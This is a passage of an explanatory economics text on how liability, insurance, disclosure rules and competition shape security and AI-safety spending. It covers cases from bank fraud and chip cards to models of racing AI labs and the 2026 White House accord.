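Anderson concluded that British banks had become careless and that a wave of fraud followed. In a later essay, *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), he wrote that US banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered less fraud. Many US banks had put video cameras in their machines, which helped them identify who had made a withdrawal. Anderson relied more on individual cases than on systematic counts, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the refund rule.

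A lender that can treat a customer's complaint as a crime has little reason to look for any fault in its own systems. For example, John Munden, a British policeman, complained to his building society about withdrawals he said he hadn't made, and in 1994 a court convicted him of attempted fraud. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later, after the building society had refused to let the defence's expert examine its systems.

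Much of what companies spend on security may go toward avoiding liability. Anderson argued in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems are "at least as much about shedding liability" as about reducing risk. An AI developer could similarly spend its safety budget on usage terms and on records that prove a customer broke them.

### The American switch to chip cards

Until the mid-2010s most US payment cards relied on a magnetic stripe, which thieves could copy. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, so thieves can't reuse a stolen one. Chips work only if the bank issues new cards and the store buys new terminals. Banks bore most of the losses from counterfeit cards in stores, so a store that bought a terminal mainly saved its customers' banks money.

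Without any government order, Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud. From October 1, 2015, a store had to pay if the card had a chip and the store couldn't read it. *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (Chicago Fed, 2015) explains that the loss now fell on whichever side still relied on the magnetic stripe instead of EMV, the chip standard. If both sides or neither had chip technology, the bank still paid.

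The National Retail Federation, a retailers' lobby, estimated that chip-card terminals cost about $2,000 each with installation and software, or roughly $30 billion for the whole country. Whether that was worthwhile for a store depended on its size. According to the Kansas City Fed, counterfeit fraud on debit cards that used networks such as Visa and Mastercard was about 9 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015. At that rate, a store with $1 million a year in card sales would recover the price of one terminal in just over two years, while a store with $100,000 would need 22 years. However, criminals could move to stores that still used the magnetic stripe, so a store that waited risked losing more than the average.

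Fraud fell sharply at stores that switched to chip terminals. Mastercard reported a 54% drop in fraud costs for the year to April 2016 at stores that had finished or nearly finished the change, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016). Visa reported a 76% drop at stores with chip terminals, according to Commerce Bank's *EMV cards are resulting in a 76 percent drop in card-present fraud*. Both networks had promoted the switch. Fraud fell much less nationally, partly because only 26% of in-person card spending was made by chip in 2016. The table combines figures from the Federal Reserve (2018) and from Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*.

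| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| All in-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Online and other remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person and remote together | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

Criminals moving online is probably only part of the explanation. People were also shopping online more, and Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no surge in the online fraud rate for debit cards after the switch. On the larger networks, the rate rose from 14.3 to 16.9 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015, before the new rule could have had much effect, and by less than 2 cents in the next two years.

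The improvement in stores didn't last everywhere either. By 2021 the counterfeit rate for debit cards on the larger networks was back at 9.1 cents per $100, compared with about 0.1 cents for cards in Australia and France. The Kansas City Fed suggests that criminals copied stripes at places such as fuel pumps and put them on cards with deliberately damaged chips, so that the terminal would read the stripe instead. Gas stations didn't face the new liability rule until October 2020.

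The counterfeit rule gave stores a reason to read the chip but not to ask for a PIN. Many other countries required a PIN with the chip, but the larger US networks required a signature instead until 2018, and then neither. Their debit fraud from lost and stolen cards rose from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.5 cents in 2021. PINs helped prevent fraud. Gerdes and colleagues found that in 2015, in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN had less than a third of the fraud rate of in-person payments without one.

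The card networks could also move the loss easily because banks and stores both had to follow their rules. Someone injured by an AI system they never used has no contract with its developer, so no private network can arrange compensation in the same way.

### Telling people about data breaches

In 2002 California passed the first US law requiring companies to tell people when somebody had stolen their personal data. Another 44 states had followed by the end of 2009. Lawmakers hoped that people would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that companies would improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment.

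*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) concluded that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%. The study used reports from victims in all 50 states to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, between 2002 and 2009. It compared changes in identity theft in states that had just passed a law with changes in the others, as Cohen and Einav did in their study of seatbelt laws, and allowed for income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

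The size of the effect is uncertain. A working version by Romanosky and colleagues estimated it at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an earlier version, with data up to 2007, found only about 2%. Stricter laws didn't seem to work better than weaker ones.

The 5.7% figure may understate the laws' effect. The researchers describe it as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but their data covered identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets. In one set of Secret Service cases, companies were the source of about 27% of the thefts that investigators could trace. If that share is typical and the laws affected only those thefts, they prevented about a fifth of them.

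It is less clear that the laws made companies more careful. The working paper mentions the retailer TJ Maxx, which reported costs of $178 million after thieves took more than 47 million customer records. That is less than $4 per record, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%. Customers also often did little to protect themselves. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

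Companies would have more to fear from a breach if customers left afterward. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, a chain of home improvement stores. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined debit card sales at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. It compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main rival, with the 114 that were farther away, because angry customers could easily switch if a Lowe's was nearby. It found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost business after the news came out.

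The estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a drop of 15%, but the estimate for store visits makes a drop of more than about 5% unlikely. Customers had little reason to leave, because banks refund most card fraud. An AI developer's customers may have even less reason to leave after an accident that hurt somebody else.

### How much protection is worth buying

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under certain assumptions, even a company that pays for every breach should spend no more on security than about 37% of the loss it expects from breaches.

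Suppose a breach would cost the company L and has a probability of v if the company spends nothing more on security. If each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, spending z lowers the probability to

**S(z) = v e^(−kz)**

Here k measures how well the spending works. The company wants to minimize z + S(z)L, the total of its spending and its expected loss. As a share of the original expected loss vL, the best spending is

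**z / (vL) = ln(x) / x, where x = kvL**

This share is largest, at 1/e or 37%, when x equals e (about 2.72). At that point the company removes 63% of the risk and accepts the rest. If protection works much better than that, the company should spend a smaller share. When x is 100, for example, it should spend less than 5% of its expected loss. If x is below 1, protection works too poorly to be worth buying.

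Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for a second formula, in which the benefits of spending shrink in a different way. They also assumed that the company cares only about average costs, decides once, and can raise its spending in small steps. In 2006 Jan Willemson showed that the ceiling isn't universal by constructing formulas that met Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but made it worthwhile to spend half the expected loss.

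The running example also breaks the rule for some values of λ, because its safeguard is all or nothing. A developer with a λ of 60% expects to lose $24 million a year. The $10 million safeguard costs 42% of that, which is over the ceiling, but it saves $12 million, so it is worth buying.

The ceiling helps explain why a security budget can look sensible to a company and far too small to everyone else. At a λ of 30%, the developer expects to lose $12 million a year and would spend at most $4.4 million under the rule. Society expects to lose $40 million, so its ceiling is $14.7 million.

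### Cyber insurance and ransomware

Once companies had to disclose breaches, the people affected could sue them, and companies began buying insurance against the suits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a 2012 Department of Homeland Security meeting at which officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts for them. Insurers could revise their demands every year, while a regulator might take many years to write one rule.

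Insurers instead came to rely on long questionnaires. A company might truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even though it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers couldn't check such details well, so most set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security usually paid the same as before.

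The answers could also be wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money. Travelers said the manufacturer had claimed to use MFA widely but used it only for its firewall. Travelers had found this gap only after the attack, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

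Cyber insurance was very profitable for years. In 2017 US insurers paid out only 32.4% of their cyber premiums in claims, according to Trout, although that year's NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion. Insurers normally aim for 40–60%, so their early prices look too high on average. But those prices didn't cover the losses insurers faced as ransomware spread. The share paid out rose to about 67% in 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

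Trout blames the pandemic for this surge, but Schwarcz and Wolff date it to 2019 and 2020, so it seems to have begun before the pandemic. Competition had also kept insurers from requiring much of their customers. Trout and colleagues think that common minimum standards could have spread MFA much sooner and reduced the ransomware losses. Riedenstein gives insurers more credit, writing that their nervousness about cyber risks in the 2010s helped make MFA standard.

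### How lawyers hid the lessons

Insurers should have been able to learn from the attacks they paid for. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that the lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. A report that a company had ignored a known weakness could help its customers win in court, which would cost an insurer that covers lawsuits more money.

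The lawyers had reason to worry. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it an outside firm's report on its data breach.

Suppose a full report would save an insurer $200,000 in future claims but add $1 million to the settlement of the current suit. The insurer does better without the report, even if other companies would have learned a great deal from it. Greater liability, such as punitive damages for near misses, could make AI developers just as reluctant to record their failures.

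Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require reports and tests instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. In 2022, twenty years after California's first breach law, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The requirement still hadn't taken effect when Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025. They concede that regulators will also struggle to decide which AI safeguards to require.

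### Whether underwriting improved

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts the criticism about lawyers but thinks cyber insurers have improved in other ways. Many now scan customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year, often with help from cloud companies, instead of relying on a yearly form. They also broadly agree on some minimum requirements, including MFA and software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. In 2021 several large insurers set up a company, CyberAcuView, to pool their data.

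There is some evidence about which precautions prevent claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by turning off features they didn't need, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Those that used MFA for all remote logins, administrators and sensitive data were only 1.4 times less likely. This suggests that MFA, the most famous requirement, wasn't the most useful. But companies that harden their systems probably take many other precautions too, so the figures don't show how much hardening alone would help a careless company.

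Insurers can scan customers' systems instead of relying on customers' answers about their security, which may be unreliable. The insurer Coalition reported in 2024 that customers with a certain Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those without one. The exposed device may not have caused all the extra claims, but it is a warning sign. An insurer can detect it from outside and tell the customer to fix it.

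Trout also reports that premiums have come back down and that the share of them paid out in claims has returned to its pre-pandemic level, which together suggest that claims fell. The drop in premiums matters because higher prices alone could lower the share. If insurers collect $100 million and pay out $67 million, doubling their prices cuts the share to about 34% even if claims stay the same. Better security may be one reason claims fell, but insurers also wrote more exclusions for disasters, which reduce claims without reducing harm.

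Trout argues that even crude insurance pricing can discourage some risk-taking, because premiums rise with a company's size. Suppose a developer pays $50 million a year, and its premium depends only on how much people use its model. If use doubles, the premium rises by $50 million, so the developer will expand only if the extra use earns more than that. But adding the safeguard in the running example would still not lower its premium.

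Cyber insurance also covers too little of the harm to have a large effect on security spending. Trout and colleagues report that insurance pays for only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach. Across the whole economy, it covers 1% to 10% of cyber losses.

### When the software maker pays

Most of these rules put the cost on the company that used the software, while the company that wrote it usually paid little. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Trout puts the worldwide cost in the tens of billions of dollars. Delta Air Lines said it had lost $500 million, and CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue much of its case, including a claim of gross negligence (extreme carelessness), which a contract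 often can't excuse.

The White House proposed in 2023 that Congress make software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress didn't pass such a law. The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold there. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any weakness that attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. The duty also covers products that were on sale before that date, and it makes it much harder for lawyers to keep a failure quiet.

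The rest of the act applies from December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, sell them without known exploitable weaknesses, and usually provide security updates for at least five years. The maximum fine will be €15 million or 2.5% of annual worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, that is $250 million. If the act required the $10 million safeguard, the safeguard would pay for itself if omitting it created at least a 4% yearly chance of the maximum fine.

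The act requires security against attackers, so it wouldn't stop a developer from selling a model that gives a criminal useful advice. It also leaves out many services that people use only through a website. An AI app that people download would normally count as a product, but the same model on a web page might not.

The act may also help people who sue. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a European airline in Delta's position would still have to argue about its contract.

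## Competition between AI developers

Rules like Europe's make it more expensive to sell a dangerous product, whether or not a company has rivals. If a safeguard delays a release, its cost also depends on what rivals do in the meantime. A developer may then be better off without the safeguard, even if it pays for all the harm it causes.

### The cost of a delay

In the running example, a developer with a λ of 100% gains a net $10 million a year from the safeguard. Suppose its model would earn $500 million a year in profit, or about $10 million a week. If the safeguard delays the release by much more than a week, and the developer never recovers the lost profit, the developer is better off without the safeguard.

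If a safeguard delays a model's release, a developer with no rivals might still recover most of the profit later, because its customers would have to wait. If the developer has rivals, customers may sign up with whichever company releases first, and the delayed model may be on sale for only a few months before a newer one replaces it. A delay also costs more when the model is more valuable, so it can cost far more than the safeguard.

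Suppose two developers, each with a λ of 100%, are about to release competing models, and the safeguard takes three extra weeks. If only one waits, it loses $30 million in profit to the other, but if both wait, neither loses sales. The table shows what a developer gains or loses in the first year, compared with the case where both release without the safeguard.

| | Rival adds the safeguard | Rival leaves it out |
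|---|---|---|
| Developer adds the safeguard | +$10 million | −$20 million |
| Developer leaves it out | +$30 million | $0 |

Each developer earns $20 million more by leaving the safeguard out, whatever its rival does. Both therefore leave it out, although each would earn $10 million more if both added it. A law requiring both to add it would solve the problem, much as a mandate let carmakers install airbags without losing customers to cheaper rivals. If the delay from adding the safeguard cost only $8 million, each developer would add it without a law.

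### A model of three racing labs

Since the late 1970s, economists have built models of companies racing to invent something first. In the early models, the research itself posed no danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, applied the idea to AI and showed how the reward for finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Each developer in that model makes only one decision. Newer models also include danger that builds up over time, or let companies react to one another.

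In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs as they progress from the first AI system that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research (work on stronger AI systems), safety research and serving customers. A catastrophe, which in the model is mainly a loss of control over AI, becomes more likely as AI systems grow more capable and improve faster, and less likely as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage, but it also spends longer there.

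A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize representing commercial leadership. A lab a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with about 33% when all three are level.

When one lab delays by a month, it loses 0.25% of its expected earnings because the money arrives later, and another 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize. If the lab expects to earn $2 billion, it loses $5 million and $50 million. Suppose the safeguard in the running example delayed it by a month. If every other lab waited too, the first year's $10 million gain at a λ of 100% would cover the $5 million. If the lab waited alone, it would need more than five years of such gains to cover the $55 million.

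Slowing down also reduces the chance of catastrophe, but one lab's delay removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three. So a lab will slow down only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the total danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. In general, the threshold is

**N r + κ(N − 1)π**

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn. If a common rule sets the same pace for every lab, no lab gains or loses a lead, so the threshold is r, or 0.25%. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25%, a racing lab will accept the delay only if it would raise that chance to about 27%, while labs under the common rule would accept it for a rise to 25.06%.

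The table shows Gan's main results. The 37 months in the second row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Computing used for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
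| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | about 28 | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | about 15 | 81% |

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% in the first row are inputs, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing into capability research. The 69 months are an output of the model.

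The common rule nearly halts the labs' work. They finish only because of the model's assumption that their computing power keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it about 2,900 times in 69 months. Investors might not pay for that much hardware if the labs hardly used it for new AI models.

The case for slowing down also depends on what safety researchers learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, a slower pace would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, racing is still much riskier than the common rule, which lowers the chance to 3.8%. But a racing lab then accepts a month's delay for a 1.7% cut in danger, which is much closer to the trade-off under the common rule.

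Gan counts only what the labs stand to lose. Also counting everyone else's losses would favor a slower pace, and counting the benefits people would get from having better AI sooner would favor a faster one.

### Liability, safety budgets and restraint in a race

The second row of the table illustrates the possible effect of liability. If each lab had to count the losses its research might cause the other two, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, even though the labs still competed for the prize. A higher λ can therefore make a race much safer, but the labs would have to pay for the risk before any catastrophe ruined them.

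Requiring more safety work achieves less in this model. If every lab must use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. If the labs also followed a common rule on capability research, the chance would be 4.1%. The racing labs respond to the extra safety by raising capability research from 50% of their computing to 75%, just as drivers in Peltzman's theory drove faster because their cars were safer.

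That response leaves no computing for customers. It is possible only because the labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race. Real developers need that income to pay for their computers, so they would probably speed up less.

More productive safety research has a similar effect. If it became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the labs would speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

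A single cautious lab can't reduce the risk much either. If only one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring.

Gan finds one other way to slow the race completely. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what the labs did publish. Gan's model also leaves out criminals who might misuse the published research.

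### When two firms slow down by choice

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one pace and keeps to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time in response to each other. Each can pause, race at full speed or choose anything in between, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. There is no danger as long as neither firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Once one does, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

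Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it races, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks when its rival races. Safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed, so firms must slow to that pace to avoid all danger. If both firms slow down, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps racing whether or not it slows.

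The outcome depends on these two amounts. Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 15%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. A firm that slows down then loses 2.5% a year if the other does too, and 10% a year if it doesn't. The table assumes that the firms start level with each other and with safety research, and that the risk is constant once their AI gets ahead of that research.

| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety research | What the firms do |
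|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Race |
| 2.5% to 10% | Race or slow down, depending on how each expects the other to respond |
| Above 10% | Slow down, because racing forever no longer pays even against a rival that never slows |

In the middle range, both firms would earn more if both slowed down. They can keep to the slower pace if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up. But a firm that slows down on its own may lose its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too.

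Slowing down is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster and when firms are more willing to wait for profits. Greater danger also makes it easier, but only if the firms recognize the danger. If the true risk is 8% a year and they believe it is 2%, they will race. They will also race if safety research starts too far behind, because the leader would have to wait too long for it to catch up.

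The firms ignore the harm a disaster would do to the public, so they may race even when the risk is higher than society would accept. Liability can't correct this in the model, because the firms already lose everything they have in a disaster.

Secrecy makes mutual restraint harder, and leading companies already have internal models stronger than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model secrecy as a delay before a firm learns of its rival's progress, during which the rival can speed up unnoticed. With the numbers above and a six-month delay, a firm that sped up would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival could react, and the rival could never catch up if both then raced. In the middle range of risk, the firms can therefore keep to the slower pace only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company,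 such as staff from the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay.

Both firms in this model can see how far safety research has come and agree on how dangerous it is to get ahead of that research. Real developers disagree about both, so one might accuse another of breaking the truce when the two had only judged the danger differently.

### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment on how people behave in a simple race. The analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. Each played a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and paid more. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round,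 so it lasted nine rounds on average.

The player who got farther won 100 units of play money, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could then lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

On average, two players who always chose the safe option would each earn about 59 units. Two who always chose the unsafe option would each earn about 61 units if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. People still often chose the unsafe option at all three maximum risk levels.

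The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People made about as many unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The strongest pattern the researchers found afterwards was that people copied their rivals. When the two players were level and one had just chosen the safe option, that player's odds of making an unsafe choice next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe.

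Players who had fallen behind also made more unsafe choices. After a round in which both players had chosen the safe option, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. The effect disappeared, and may even have reversed, after rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option and the rival the safe one.

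The title's claim that falling behind "drives" unsafe development is too strong. The researchers acknowledge that these later findings are exploratory and don't establish cause and effect. Every group also faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without competition. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI developer can impose much of its risk on other people.

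### Competing on reliability

Competition makes products less safe when it rewards companies for arriving first. When customers can see that one product is more reliable, competition instead gives companies a reason to improve theirs, as it does for the businesses that build on AI models in Tsoy's model.

A single safeguard can involve both kinds of competition. Suppose the safeguard in the running example causes a delay that costs $15 million in lost sales, but also reduces everyday errors enough to bring in $8 million of extra profit. At a λ of 100%, the safeguard brings the developer $28 million and costs it $25 million, so the developer installs it. If customers didn't notice the improvement, the safeguard would bring in only $20 million, and the developer would leave it out.

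Easy switching between products affects the two kinds of competition differently. A developer can lose customers at once if its model performs slightly worse, but an early lead is also less valuable because customers can leave the first company when a better model appears. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a lead on a lab's odds of winning the prize reduces capability research from 50% of computing to 8% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Rules that make it easier for businesses to change AI suppliers might therefore slow the race a little, although they would also make it easier for customers to leave a developer whose safeguards made its model less useful.

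Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks the market already rewards safety. "Safety is how trust is earned," he said at the White House in September 2026 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His view is plausible for failures that customers experience themselves, though shoppers showed no clear sign of leaving Home Depot after its data breach.

### The White House accord

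Earlier that month Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of other AI companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 people also signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

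On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company promised to set up:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
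- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding".

On December 3 the companies agreed on dates with the government. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold their first board reviews by then. But they set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep all these promises and still release a new model before any audit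 was complete.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or reduce what they gain by getting ahead. The audits could reduce danger by making companies do more safety work, but in Gan's model, even a fivefold increase in the share of computing used for safety leaves a 53.6% chance of catastrophe. Making the four layers compulsory by law would not change the reward for getting ahead.

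The accord's supporters see it as a first step. In Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls it "a start", and Huang says innovation and safety don't conflict. Trump argued that AI models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord's text allows for the measures to be put into law later. One critic, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

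The complexity of the models is a reason to use the companies' own experts, but it doesn't motivate the companies to act on what the experts find. The auditors could help by showing rivals how far each company has advanced, since secrecy is one of the main obstacles to slowing down in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Gan points out that the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

A formal agreement to slow down would go further, but it could break competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. A government rule would avoid some of that legal risk and bind developers that never signed the accord. Foreign developers could still move faster unless their own governments adopted similar limits.

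The accord might still raise λ slightly, because a developer that ignored standards written by six leading companies could find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim. But those companies would increase their own legal risk by writing demanding standards.

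## The price of computing power

Cheaper compute makes a safeguard less expensive to run, but it also lets racing developers spend more on performance. Suppose the $10 million safeguard in the running example is a filter whose only cost is compute. If the price of compute fell by 40%, the filter would cost $6 million a year, and a developer with a λ of 30% would break even. But the developer and its rivals would also pay 40% less to train new models. If those models could do more damage, the same filter might no longer reduce the yearly chance of an accident to 1%.

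Growing use can also cancel the saving. If the price of compute halves and use doubles, the filter costs as much as before.

### Racing with cheaper compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of a race to study how the price of compute affects safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If it puts Xp into performance and Xs into safety, it achieves

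**p = B·Xp^β**

**s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)**

Here p is performance, not a probability, and s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster. Odds of 9 to 1, for example, mean a 90% chance of no disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer's safety work and performance work are, respectively, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

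A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. If it has twice the performance of its only rival, it wins two times out of three. The winner gets a prize, but a disaster destroys the prize and causes every developer a further loss. Each developer therefore wants some safety, but the compute it uses for safety can't help it win.

When the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction words this condition the other way round, but its formulas and abstract support this version.) To see why, suppose a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by k. Its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

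**k^(α − θβ)**

If θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, so the odds get worse as the developer buys more compute, because performance improves faster than the developer can make it safe.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, which puts the dividing line at θ = 1. Two developers each start with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of not causing a disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 81%. The table shows what happens if both developers quadruple both kinds of compute.

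| θ | Each developer's odds of no disaster | Chance that one developer causes none | Chance that neither causes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25.5 to 1 | 96% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% | 86% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 67% |

In the full model, developers also change how they divide their compute, so the table shows the direction of the effect but not its exact size. They could stay as safe as before by using more compute for safety, but this takes much more compute when θ is high. A developer that quadruples its performance compute needs twice as much safety compute to keep its odds at 9 to 1 if θ is 0.5, and 16 times as much if θ is 2.

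A negative θ means that better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. If customers consider only safe systems to perform well, there is little or no safety tax, and cheaper compute improves both performance and safety.

Nobody knows what θ is for severe AI accidents. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew, which suggests that cheaper compute could sometimes help. But that research concerns everyday behavior, and θ could be much higher for catastrophes, because a model needs no filter against designing weapons until it is able to design one, and then it may need several.

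### Cheaper compute for one developer

A government or cloud company could also give a discount to one developer and not its rivals. In the model, a large enough discount can bring the probability of a disaster as close to zero as desired. The rivals can hardly compete, so the favored developer no longer has to concentrate on performance and can spend its cheap compute on safety.

This depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that would earn more from a stronger AI system even without rivals would still have a reason to raise performance. The policy would also give one company something close to a monopoly on advanced AI, and the model leaves out the harm that monopoly might cause.

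A smaller discount may make a disaster more likely. Unless θ is fairly low, the favored developer uses some of its cheaper compute to improve performance faster than safety, while its rival is still close enough to compete.

In one set of examples, one developer is twice as productive at performance as the other, and the government can halve the price of compute for either or both. When θ is moderately high, helping the stronger developer is safest, because a bigger lead lets it spend more on safety. When θ is higher still, giving no discount is safest, though helping the stronger developer is still better than helping the weaker one.

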